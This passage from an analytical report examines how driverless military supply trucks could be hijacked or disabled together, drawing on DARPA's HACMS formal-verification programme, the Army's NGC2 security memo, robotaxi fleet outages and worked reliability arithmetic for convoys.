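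GAO did not identify the systems, so the number of vehicles among them is unknown. Its findings are still relevant to driverless trucks, which have radios, maintenance ports and parts that could be tampered with, all of which GAO listed as possible ways in.

The latest official reports contain fewer results. DOT&E's *FY 2024 Annual Report* (2025) repeats that realistic tests routinely reveal new vulnerabilities, a remark about vulnerabilities in general. According to DOT&E, the findings on the newest cannon-armed Stryker are in a classified report from November 2024. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) urges testers to look for cyber vulnerabilities early, when they cost less to fix. The self-driving heavy truck is not among the 28 Army programmes it lists.

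The Army has also been slow to test the Common Tactical Truck, its planned replacement for ordinary supply trucks. Soldiers tried twelve prototypes in August and September 2024, but DOT&E notes that the Army did not intend the trial to support a survivability assessment. Cyber tests were planned for later, but Janes reported that the Army then paused the programme.

The Pentagon's written rules on cyber testing are getting stricter. The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a manual in force since 25 February, sets out how to test systems against cyberattack during development. It covers a system's whole life, including updates after soldiers have received it, according to ExecutiveGov (2026). That should suit trucks whose driving software keeps changing. However, GAO found that staff cuts since May 2025 limit how widely and deeply DOT&E, the office that checks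 the work, can oversee weapons programmes, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

### Four vehicles, all taken over

The most informative public tests of hijacking come from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began this programme in August 2012 to prevent hijacking by writing vehicle software that engineers could prove correct, instead of repairing faults after attackers had found them.

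The programme used four vehicles: a hobbyist's quadcopter, a Boeing helicopter called the Unmanned Little Bird, an American-built car, and the LandShark, a small ground robot mostly used for border patrol and mine clearance. Before any of them was rebuilt, a red team led by Draper Laboratories spent a month on each and took over all four. Kathleen Fisher, the programme's manager, told Seffers and Ackerman that a month was "not a particularly significant level of effort".

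According to *HACMS*, DARPA's own account, Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune to cyberattack. The red team broke in within an hour by exploiting configuration and memory-handling errors in other companies' components, then reached the flight-control computer. The quadcopter was even easier to break into, partly because its radio link was unencrypted. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues describe both break-ins and the rebuilding that followed in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*.

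### Partitioning

In the original vehicles, an attacker who broke into one piece of software could reach the rest. The researchers therefore divided the software into partitions, which are compartments with controlled connections between them. On a driverless truck, the method would work roughly like this:

1. Engineers list the programs and the connections each one needs. The radio program passes orders to a checking program, which passes the authorised ones to the driving program. The camera program sends video to the radio program and has no connection to the driving program.
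2. A microkernel, the small core of an operating system, gives each program its own area of memory and a permission for each connection on the list.
3. When a program tries to use memory or a connection for which it has no permission, the microkernel and the processor block it.
4. A software tool generates the settings directly from the engineers' list, so a programmer can't open an extra connection by accident.

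An attacker who takes over the camera program can ruin the video but cannot command the driving program. The attacker can still send garbage to the radio program, because that connection is permitted, so the radio program has to cope with any input. DARPA attributes a significant share of successful attacks to faults in parsers, the routines that turn incoming data into something a program can use. The HACMS researchers applied formal verification to parsers as well.

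The partitions depend on the microkernel, so an attacker who corrupts it defeats all of them at once. HACMS used a microkernel called seL4, whose developers had proved mathematically that it enforces the separation.

### How a proof works

Suppose a truck must never travel faster than 60 km/h. The engineers write a specification that the program must never send the engine controller a speed above 60. The program sends 60 if the ordered speed is above 60, and otherwise sends the ordered speed.

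Testing would mean trying many orders and looking at the results. If a computer stores the speed as a 64-bit number, there are about 18 billion billion possible orders, and trying them all at a billion per second would take around 585 years. A proof needs only two cases:

- If the ordered speed is above 60, the program sends 60, which is not more than 60.
- If the ordered speed is 60 or less, the program sends that speed, which is not more than 60 either.

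Every possible order falls into one of these cases, so the program meets its specification. Formal verification applies the same kind of reasoning to real software. The proofs are too long for people to verify reliably, so a separate program called a proof checker checks every step. For seL4, the proofs extend down to the machine code that the processor runs.

Nobody can prove a whole vehicle's software in one piece. Cofer and colleagues gave each component a contract, consisting of what it assumes about the components around it and what it guarantees in return. A tool then checked whether the contracts together implied the result they wanted. For the truck, the reasoning would be:

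**The checking program passes on only authorised orders, and the driving program can receive orders only from the checking program. Therefore the truck carries out only authorised orders.**

If the tool cannot find a proof, it produces a counterexample, a specific sequence of events that breaks the rule. Engineers can then see what they overlooked. They have to establish the lowest-level contracts in some other way, such as ordinary testing, so a proof about the whole system may rest partly on tests.

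The researchers also wrote much of the new code in Ivory, a language they designed to rule out common memory errors. Programmers working in Ivory can't make most of these errors, so nobody has to prove that each program is free of them.

### Attacking the rebuilt aircraft

According to DARPA, researchers rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. Cofer and colleagues say they used their methods for all of the software, but they also describe the camera program as an untrusted component running inside an ordinary Linux system. This may account for some of the roughly 20,000 lines that were not rewritten.

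The helicopter was a harder case, because Boeing's engineers had to work around software that already existed. They did it in three phases:

- They put seL4 underneath the existing software on the mission computer, which communicates with the ground.
- They rewrote part of the mission computer's software in Ivory and added new checks on who was giving orders.
- They rewrote some of the flight computer's control software but kept its commercial operating system, which had no proof.

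The researchers accepted that last gap because the flight computer could communicate with the outside world only through the mission computer.

The red team then had six weeks to attack the helicopter, and it failed even with the design documents and source code, which an enemy would not normally have. DARPA next gave the team control of the camera partition, as if it had already broken in, but it could neither reach the other systems nor disrupt them. The researchers repeated the test in flight with two pilots on board, who reported that the helicopter flew the same as before.

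The flight was probably less dangerous than DARPA suggests when it presents it as a willingness to stake two lives on the software. Cofer and colleagues mention that a safety pilot could switch off the helicopter's autonomous functions. The flights included two realistic kinds of attack, one from a compromised maintenance device and one from tampered camera software that tried to change the route. The final software stopped both. The second kind matters for supply trucks because they will contain parts and software from many companies.

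The red team concluded in its final report, quoted by Cofer and colleagues, that the aircraft could withstand most kinds of attack and that few systems in service, even hardened ones, did as well. It found no failure of separation and no memory corruption in the verified components. Hackers at DEF CON, a security conference, later tried to break into the quadcopter and also failed.

This is strong evidence that the rebuilt vehicles were much harder to hijack, but weaker evidence about how much the proofs contributed, because the researchers changed so many things at once. They added encryption to a quadcopter that had none, changed the programming language, divided the software into partitions and replaced the operating system. Encryption alone would have closed one of the easiest ways into the quadcopter. No test compared partitioned software without proofs to partitioned software with them.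 The proofs probably mattered most in the camera test, where the red team was already inside and only the separation between partitions could stop it.

Later accounts of the programme also tend to be exaggerated. *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* (Mills, Kapadia and Price, 2025), an article by two serving Army officers and a retired one, describes hackers having full access "for months" in one passage and for six weeks, which is DARPA's figure, in another.

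### The Army's trucks

HACMS also had a ground team, led by HRL Laboratories, that included the Army's vehicle research centre. According to *SMACCM*, a project page from Trustworthy Systems, the Australian group that worked on seL4, the ground team's approach differed from the air team's in that it wanted engineers who were not experts in proofs to be able to build the software. Proved parts would run alongside ordinary ones and be protected from them, which suits an army that will never be able to rewrite all its software.

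The ground team tried this on a small research robot and then on a Heavy Equipment Transporter, the truck the Army uses to carry tanks. The truck had a self-driving kit, and software based on seL4 replaced or ran alongside the existing systems. A red team from Assured Information Security analysed it, and the ground team showed the truck at the programme's final demonstration in Virginia in April 2017.

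The transporter is the programme's closest equivalent to a driverless supply truck, but much less has been published about it than about the helicopter. DARPA counts self-driving convoy trucks among its successes but doesn't say how long the attack lasted, what access the attackers had or what they tried. The argument here therefore relies mainly on the helicopter's results. The helicopter's computers did much the same jobs as a truck's, but a helicopter in the air doesn't have to recognise ditches or people in the road.

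The Army ran a more recent test in 2024 on an MRZR, a light off-road vehicle made by Polaris, as part of Assured Micropatching, a DARPA programme that develops tools for repairing software whose original source code is no longer available. According to Mills and colleagues, even a red team that had hacked the vehicle could not make it do anything its operator had not approved. If that holds up, it is a better result than keeping attackers out, which no army can count on doing for a vehicle's whole life. But the article reports the outcome in one sentence, without the number of attempts, and was written to persuade the Army to adopt these methods.

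The Army has not said publicly whether the kit for its new heavy truck uses any of this software. Mills and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that the Army was considering applying formal methods to an entire line of purchases instead of a single vehicle, but did not name the line.

### What a proof leaves open

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification can be wrong. The speed rule above, for example, sets no lower limit, so an order to drive at minus 100 km/h would pass through unchanged, and the truck might reverse at full speed. The program would still provably meet its specification. A proof checker can't detect a missing rule, so a person has to anticipate reversing and write it into the specification.

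The most serious gap for a military fleet may be the misuse of an authorised operator's identity. Cofer and colleagues assumed that a legitimate operator may give any order, including one that destroys the aircraft, since an army might have a reason to do so. Their software therefore carries out any properly authorised order. If an attacker takes over an operator's identity, they write, "no straightforward mitigation is possible". A fleet can therefore lose every truck through one poorly protected control station, even if all the trucks run proved software. The Volpe Center's attention to operators' workstations looks sensible for that reason.

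They also accepted that nobody can prove a radio message will arrive, because an enemy can always jam the link. They could require only that the aircraft begin its fallback behaviour when the link failed. Proving that it does so still leaves an army to choose the fallback.

A proof about software also assumes that the processor works as its manual describes. In 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, faults in widely used processors that could let one program read another's data despite the operating system's protections. A supplier could also deliver a chip that someone had tampered with.

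Some of the helicopter's code had no proof. The flight computer kept its commercial operating system, and most of the tool that assembled the final software was also unproved. Unproved code can contain bugs even in small, careful projects. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how testing a fully proved compression program with huge numbers of unusual inputs revealed a memory error in the supporting software underneath.

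Companies may also describe a product as verified when only part of it is. In February 2026 the firm Symbolic Software published five vulnerabilities in encryption libraries from Cryspen, which promotes its work as formally verified. In *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), Symbolic Software accuses Cryspen of blocking its account and closing its proposed corrections. Cryspen responded with an article on the strengths and limits of formal verification. Symbolic Software's account is one side of a bitter dispute, but an army buying driving kits should ask which parts of the software have been proved correct. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, similarly complains that people mean many different things when they call software verified.

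False sensor data can still mislead software that has been proved correct. If a truck receives a false satellite position, proved navigation software will follow its specification and calculate the wrong route. Engineers can specify that the truck must compare its satellite position with its wheel sensors, and prove that the program does so, but they still have to choose how large a difference to allow.

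Neural networks, which many self-driving systems use to recognise objects, are even harder to verify. A proof needs an exact specification, and nobody can specify in pixels what counts as a person. Researchers can prove narrower properties, such as that small changes to one particular image will not change the network's output. A truck can also keep the network in its own partition and pass its output through a simple proved program, like the one that limits speed. That program would block a command to drive at 100 km/h, but it would not detect that the network had mistaken a soldier for a bush. Mills and colleagues concede that formal methods "are not a silver bullet" and that large networks give enemies new ways to corrupt data and exploit the algorithms. DARPA has several research programmes on the problem.

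### Would this remove 80 to 90 per cent of vulnerabilities?

DARPA estimates that applying formal methods broadly could eliminate 80 to 90 per cent of the US military's cyber vulnerabilities. Mills and colleagues quote the figure without explaining how DARPA reached it. DARPA has also spent more than a decade funding these methods, so it isn't a neutral judge of them.

Formal verification could plausibly prevent 80 per cent or more of security vulnerabilities. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* puts memory errors at 70 per cent of the total, and formal verification can also prevent flaws in encryption, ways round login checks, and faults that depend on the timing of two processes. However, the 70 per cent figure is best known from Microsoft's and Google's counts in their own software, and the mix of vulnerabilities in a truck's software may be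 different. Safer programming languages would also provide some of the benefit without any proofs.

The bigger difficulty is that the percentage, like a plain count of entry points, ignores how much each vulnerability helps an attacker. Suppose a truck has 200 vulnerabilities and the Army removes 90 per cent of them. The remaining 20 may all be in the camera partition, where an attacker can do little with them, but if even one is in the program that checks orders, it may be enough to take command of the truck.

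The estimate also depends on what counts as a vulnerability. Formal methods would not have changed the default passwords that GAO described, and they don't stop jamming or prevent a person from halting a truck by stepping in front of it. The figure of 80 to 90 per cent is believable as a rough guess at the share of programming faults the military could avoid in code it can rebuild, but it is not an estimate of how many fewer trucks an enemy would stop, mislead or capture.

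The estimate also depends heavily on the condition "broadly applied." Verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). The helicopter's original mission software had 87,000 lines, ten times as many, so proving all of it at the same rate would have taken 200 person-years. The HACMS air team had $18 million and four and a half years, and it proved the most important parts and isolated the rest.

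### Proofs are getting much cheaper

AI has changed this calculation within the past year. In October 2026, Anthropic and a company called Theorem published proofs about 123 widely used open-source software libraries. The AI model Claude wrote the proofs, and the project took a few weeks. Such work used to require years of expert effort, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

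The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where test programs feed data into a library. For each one, Claude proved that the program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check for any input up to 64 megabytes. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it found. The libraries may still have other bugs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

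Comparing a few weeks with seL4's 20 person-years overstates the change, because the two proofs cover different things. The seL4 team proved that the microkernel meets its specification and keeps programs apart. A library proved free of crashes and memory errors can still give wrong answers. But such a proof would rule out the kind of error the red team used to get into the helicopter's original software.

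People don't need to trust the AI's reasoning either. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, so it doesn't matter if a model produces nonsense before it finds a valid one. The checker is a small program that experts can examine closely. This is an advantage over asking an AI to review code, because the AI may confidently make a mistake that no one notices.

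The Anthropic work also applies to compiled code, the form a processor runs. Fisher told Seffers and Ackerman that HACMS had given up on verifying existing code and would write new code instead. An army that adds driving kits to old trucks can't replace every program on board, and a supplier may refuse to hand over its source code. Proofs about compiled code could let the army check such software without rewriting it. They would also suit a fleet that receives regular updates, since changing a program can invalidate its proof.

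These libraries are still several steps from use in a truck. The proofs assume a program that does one thing at a time on a RISC-V processor, whereas driving software runs many tasks at once and must finish each on time. The helicopter's two computers used x86 and PowerPC processors. Progress on x86 has been quick. Eight days after Anthropic's results, Leip (2026) announced a proof covering an entire x86 program running on Linux, in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. That program also ran on its own and did not control a vehicle.

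Attackers benefit from the same models. Anthropic warns that AI can now easily find and exploit the bugs in most software, so a truck running code that hasn't been proved correct is at greater risk than it was when HACMS ended. Meanwhile, the old argument that proofs are too expensive for ordinary vehicles is getting weaker.

Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved from producing proofs to deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. "Never crash" is a useful start for a software library, but for an ammunition truck, soldiers and engineers have to agree on who may change its route, whether an order from a valid account can ever be refused, and what the truck should do if two authorised people disagree.

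## Shared control networks and failures that reach every vehicle

An intruder who takes over a fleet's only control station can cause a common-mode failure, in which one fault or intrusion disables or misdirects many vehicles at once because they depend on the same thing. This may be a server, a satellite service, a map, a program that every truck runs, or a team that answers the trucks' requests for help.

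One vehicle's failure can also cause another's, which is a different problem from the failure of a shared server. Reuters reported that in a US Navy test off California in July 2025, a drone boat stalled and another ran into it and vaulted over its deck. More distance between the boats might have prevented the collision, but it would not help vehicles that depend on the same failed server.

### Twenty trucks and a 5 per cent risk

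Suppose an army sends 20 trucks on a supply run and compares two kinds of risk. With separate risks, each truck has its own 5 per cent chance of failing to arrive, from causes that don't affect the others, such as a broken axle. With a shared risk, no truck ever fails by itself, but all 20 depend on one server, which has a 5 per cent chance of failing and stopping them all. The expected loss is the same:

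**Separate risks: 20 trucks × 0.05 = 1 truck**

**Shared server: 0.05 × 20 trucks = 1 truck**

The average hides a large difference in what happens on a given run. With separate risks, the chance that every truck arrives is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36 per cent. The same method gives the other figures:

| Trucks lost in one run | Separate risks | Shared server |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 95% |
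| One | 37.7% | 0 |
| Two | 18.9% | 0 |
| Three | 6.0% | 0 |
| Four to 19 | 1.6% | 0 |
| All 20 | About 1 in 10²⁶ | 5% |

Which is worse depends on how many loads the soldiers need. If they can manage with 15, separate risks leave them short about once in 3,000 runs, and the shared server does so once in 20. If they need all 20, perhaps because the trucks carry the sections of a bridge, the shared server is much better because it delivers everything 95 per cent of the time. Most supply runs are more like the first case, because a partial delivery of fuel or water is still useful, and a unit that receives nothing is in far more trouble than one that receives 19 loads out of 20.

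The comparison sets both risks at 5 per cent for simplicity, but an army can guard one server better than it can guard 20 axles. If the server's risk falls to 1 per cent, the expected loss drops to a fifth of a truck. The chance of losing all 20 trucks is then 1 per cent, still far higher than if each truck failed independently. A shared system can therefore lose fewer trucks over a year but be more likely to lose all of them at once.

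### The beta-factor

Real fleets have both kinds of failure. Reliability engineers describe the mixture with the beta-factor, which Karl Fleming introduced in the 1970s for studies of nuclear reactor safety:

**β = rate of common failures ÷ rate of all failures**

Engineers estimate β from records of similar equipment, and values from about 1 to 10 per cent are common. Suppose each truck still has a 5 per cent chance of failing on a run, and β is 10 per cent. Shared causes account for 0.5 percentage points of that risk, and the truck's own faults account for the other 4.5. The expected loss stays at about one truck, but the whole convoy fails about once in 200 runs, or nearly twice a year for a unit that sends a convoy every day. With β at 1 per cent, the whole convoy would fail once in 2,000 runs, or about every five and a half years.

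The beta-factor is easy to misread because it is a share of failures, not a rate. If better axles halve the trucks' independent failures, β rises from 10 to about 18 per cent, even though shared failures are no more frequent than before. The simple model assumes that a common failure affects every vehicle, but it may affect only those on a certain road or running a certain software version.

A bigger difficulty in war is that an enemy may attack the server precisely because 20 trucks depend on it. A β estimated from accidental faults in peacetime would then be too low. No public record of driverless convoys is large enough to estimate β anyway, so the figures above illustrate the arithmetic and are not a forecast.

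### A security memo about the Army's command network

The US Army is building a very large shared system, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which replaces separate systems for artillery, logistics and airspace with one body of data, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). *Army Modernization* (2026), by the congressional auditors at GAO, describes four layers: applications that soldiers use, data that feeds those applications, infrastructure such as servers, and transport, meaning radios and satellite links.

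NGC2 is a command network that commanders use to follow a battle and plan, and nothing public suggests that anyone can steer a truck through it. Its security matters for driverless supply because the Army office that buys robots wants the robots' routing network to run inside it. Requests for fuel, delivery points and routes would then share a network with everything else NGC2 carries.

In an internal memo dated 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the NGC2 prototype, rated it "very high risk". Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or job, and the system kept no log of what users did. It also hosted third-party applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 severe vulnerabilities in its code, and three others each had over 200 vulnerabilities still to be assessed.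 Chiulli concluded that an enemy was likely to gain "persistent undetectable access", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*.

*Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025) reports that Chiulli also criticised what looked like a rush to add features without proper oversight, and warned of both insiders and outside attackers. For a supply fleet, the lack of logs might be the worst of these problems. If a changed delivery point sent trucks to the wrong place, investigators could not tell whether a clerk had made a mistake or an intruder had used the clerk's account. They also would not know which other deliveries to check.

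The companies and the Army disputed how much the memo still mattered:

- Anduril, which leads the prototype, called it an "outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development.
- Palantir, one of Anduril's partners, said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in the Palantir platform.
- Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the assessment was part of a process for sorting vulnerabilities and reducing the risk from them.

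Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, went further and accused people of planting the story in bad faith. He said the company had turned on features that its Lattice software already had but the first prototype did not use, according to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time*. If so, Chiulli was right about the prototype as it stood in September, and the fix was quick. Palantir's answer doesn't cover the other companies' applications, where Chiulli reported the vulnerabilities.

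No published independent test confirms that the Army has fixed everything. Mike Obadal, the Army's under secretary, said officials should raise such concerns in conversation instead of in memos. Doing so may well get faults fixed sooner, but it leaves less of a record for anyone checking later.

The Army has since described better defences. According to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), every application now goes through code scans and risk assessments before soldiers use it, and Army Cyber Command has assessed the network during tests. In a recent test, monitoring tools detected odd behaviour in one application and automatically isolated it while investigators examined it. Isolation helps against a common-mode failure because it limits how far one bad application can spread. However, the account comes from an Army officer and covers a single case. GAO notes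 that after a test in early 2026, the Army's own evaluators still listed a review of system vulnerabilities as a subject for later events.

The Army's network is becoming more uniform. In 2025 the Army gave Anduril and Lockheed Martin separate agreements for rival software prototypes, which it tried in two divisions. In June 2026 it chose one common data layer for both, which Anduril leads with Palantir as partner, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). DefenseScoop (2026) reported that Anduril hoped to finish installing it in Lockheed's division by the end of the year and that Lockheed is helping. Units that share a data layer can exchange information easily, but a flaw in that layer could affect them all.

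The Army has begun fielding NGC2, and III Armored Corps at Fort Hood is getting the transport and infrastructure layers first, according to DefenseScoop's *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (2026). The Army's tentative goal is to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032. The design includes some protection against a single break, since it uses satellites, private 5G and ground links, and its servers are supposed to work without the cloud. During a large exercise in the Mojave Desert in July 2026, some soldiers still lost access to parts of the platform for a while because of connection problems.

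### City fleets that stopped together

Robotaxi companies run the largest driverless fleets whose failures the public can observe. Their cars depend on remote staff and servers much as a military fleet would, although they operate in conditions very different from a front line.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*). The cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, but they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff before moving. With so many lights out at once, requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

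In a hypothetical example of such a backlog, ten people each answer one request a minute, but 30 requests arrive every minute. The queue grows by 20 a minute, so after half an hour 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait an hour. The fleet has stopped even though the cars, the network and the staff are all working.

Military planners want one person to oversee many vehicles, as Neya does with its boats and UGVs. This works as long as the vehicles need help at different times, but heavy snow or shelling along the main supply road could leave them all needing it at once. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, arguing after the power cut that regulators should demand proof that fleets can cope with an earthquake. An army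 could ask its suppliers for a similar test in which the whole fleet is in difficulty at the same time.

In a larger stoppage on the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, China, and police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Some passengers stayed in their cars for nearly two hours because traffic was rushing past. Nobody was injured, although other vehicles hit some of the robotaxis from behind.

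The most likely cause of the Wuhan robotaxi outage is a broken connection to Baidu's servers. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the cars lost contact with the cloud and then each followed its "minimum risk" rule and stopped where it was. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also thought a communications breakdown was more likely than a fault in the driving software, according to Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. Baidu had not published a cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

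If this explanation is right, the cars stopped because they shared both a connection and a rule. Losing the connection need not have stopped them without the rule, which by itself would have stopped a car only now and then. Because every car had the same rule, a single outage stopped at least a hundred cars within a short time. The Navy's drifting boats in August 2025 may have been a similar case. Zhu argued that the cars should have pulled over, which would have cleared the road but not completed the trips.

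After the cars stopped, China suspended new robotaxi licences, including for Baidu's competitors, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). Some cities began issuing them again after an industry-wide safety review ended in late June, as The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reports. Baidu's Wuhan service stayed shut for four months and reopened in August, only in outer districts. An army that lost a whole convoy to an unexplained fault might also ground the rest of its fleet until it found the cause. A single successful attack, or even an accident, would then help the enemy by keeping the fleet out of service for months.

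A draft Chinese national standard addresses the fault reported in Wuhan. It would require the car's own system to respond reasonably when communications become unstable or remote assistance fails, and would not allow it to leave the problem to remote staff.

A flaw shared by every vehicle in a fleet may not cause them all to fail at once. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The recall covered all of them, but only cars that came to a closed ramp could make the mistake. Spreading trucks over many routes gives them some protection from a shared flaw, but twenty trucks in one convoy have very little, because they all reach the same closed ramp within a few minutes.

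### Software updates and the maker's access

Waymo responded to the San Francisco stoppage with a software update for the whole fleet, which gives the cars more information about power cuts. A bad update distributed the same way would also reach every car.

On 19 July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines could no longer start normally, and technicians had to repair them by hand. If an update disabled driverless trucks in the same way, nobody would be aboard to restart them.

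A digital signature lets a truck check that an update came from the right company and that nobody changed it on the way, but it doesn't show that the update works or that the company's own systems were clean when it signed. In 2020, up to 18,000 customers of the American firm SolarWinds installed a properly signed update in which hackers had hidden malicious code. The hackers went on to break into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, according to the US government, which blamed Russian intelligence. A shared update channel can thus give an intruder access to thousands of systems, even if the intruder uses only a few.

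A staged release limits the damage from a faulty update. The army installs the update on two of its 20 trucks, watches them for a week and then updates the rest, so a fault that stops trucks immediately would stop only two. The other 18 keep the old software for that week, which is dangerous if the update fixes a vulnerability that an enemy has already found. A trial can also miss faults that occur only in conditions it doesn't cover. In February 2007 several American F-22 fighters lost their navigation and much of their communications as they crossed the International Date Line, because of a software error that test flights on one side of the line would have missed. They followed their tanker aircraft back to Hawaii.

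Vehicle makers often keep a permanent connection for updates, and buyers may not know what it allows. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport authority for the Oslo region, examined two electric buses underground, out of reach of outside signals: a new one from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and an older one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. Ruter found that Yutong had remote access to its bus for updates and diagnosis, including access to the systems that control the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could, in theory, stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive updates over the air.

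Ruter found no evidence that Yutong had misused this access or that anyone could drive the bus remotely. The result concerns two vehicles and shows what a maker could do, but does not show what the maker intends. The risk extends well beyond China, because any supplier that can repair a whole fleet remotely can probably also disable it, as can anyone who breaks into the supplier's systems. The supplier of an AI model may have comparable influence over the vehicles' decisions. Before buying, an army can ask who can reach the vehicles, through which connection, and whether its own staff can switch that connection off.

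Products sold under different brand names can also share parts. The 2024 Colorado State University study of electronic logging devices found hundreds of registered devices on the US market but only a few tens of distinct designs. A haulier that uses three brands might therefore have only one design. The researchers warned that attacks could spread between trucks, but they had not seen this happen on the road. The American military programmes have few software suppliers, so different brands of vehicle in those programmes might also share software.

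### Would trucks fail the way Scharre feared weapons would?

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, made the best-known military argument about simultaneous failure. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Center for a New American Security, 2016), he argued, roughly, that complex machines sooner or later fail in ways their designers did not foresee, and that an autonomous weapon that fails can keep attacking the wrong targets until a person stops it or it runs out of ammunition. Soldiers differ, so when one misjudges a situation another may not, but weapons of one type share the same software, so the conditions that make one fail can make the others fail too. He concluded that large numbers of an army's weapons could fail at once, and that an enemy could cause this by hacking them or by finding a situation that their software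 mishandles.

The US Army's heavy trucks will share driving software, since Carnegie Robotics is to supply the driving kit for all of them. Ukraine's robots share less software because they come from many manufacturers and are mostly driven remotely. A fault in one company's software there would affect only that company's models, though robots of many makes still depend on Starlink.

The premise that machines go on doing harm applies poorly to logistics trucks. A truck that stops does no further damage, apart from blocking the road. One that drives to the wrong place delivers its load there, but it doesn't choose targets or open fire. Operators also have more time to intervene than they would with a weapon. At 40 kilometres an hour, a truck on the wrong road takes three minutes to cover two kilometres. If the link works and the operator isn't also watching 19 other trucks, that gives them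 a fair chance to notice and send a correction.

Scharre's contrast with people overstates how independently people fail. Drivers in a convoy share orders, maps and a leader, so they can fail together. In March 2003, a navigation error led a convoy from the US Army's 507th Maintenance Company, with 33 soldiers in 18 vehicles, into the Iraqi city of Nasiriyah, and 11 of the soldiers died. Still, any driver can at least question the route, while 20 copies of a program will not disagree with one another.

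The argument is therefore sound on how many supply trucks might fail at once, but it overstates the direct harm, which depends a good deal on what supplies the soldiers already have. A platoon down to its last water cannot wait for someone to repair a server, as a battalion with three days of fuel could.

### One control centre or several

An army could reduce common-mode failures by having its vehicles share fewer parts, but it would also lose some of the protection that central control provides.

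A central team sees reports from every vehicle, so when ten trucks lose their position in the same valley, it can suspect jamming rather than a bad receiver on one truck. The team can also correct a fault once and send the correction to all the trucks, and it can cancel a captured vehicle's access across the whole network. Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who oversees the Army's networks, wants access to depend on who a user is and what the data is, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*. Such rules are easier to keep consistent from one place. Waymo used central control well in San Francisco when it ordered its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in groups.

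If the control centre fails, is overloaded or admits an intruder, every truck is affected. The centre also depends on its links to the trucks. A truck that has lost contact will not receive notice that the centre has cancelled a stolen account, and may go on accepting orders from that account.

With dispersed control, each battalion might have its own planning station, maps and access keys, so an intruder in one station could not command other battalions' trucks. But the army has to guard and staff more stations, probably with fewer specialists in each. Some stations receive updates late, and two may send convoys over the same narrow bridge in opposite directions. Each extra station near the front also gives an enemy another place to capture keys.

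Suppose an army divides the 20 trucks into four groups of five, each with its own station. The stations fail independently, and if one fails, the army loses all five trucks in that group. All the percentages are invented.

| Arrangement | Expected loss per run | Chance of losing any trucks | Chance of losing all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One station, 5% risk | 1 truck | 5% | 5% |
| One better-guarded station, 1% risk | 0.2 trucks | 1% | 1% |
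| Four stations, 5% risk each | 1 truck | 18.5% | 1 in 160,000 |
| Four weaker stations, 10% risk each | 2 trucks | 34.4% | 1 in 10,000 |

Using four stations nearly eliminates the risk of losing the whole convoy, even when each is twice as likely to fail as a single station would be. But small losses become frequent, and in the weakest arrangement the army loses ten times as many trucks on average as it would with one well-guarded station. Those losses might be acceptable to an army that can replace trucks but cannot leave a brigade without supplies, though perhaps not to one with 41 expensive prototypes.

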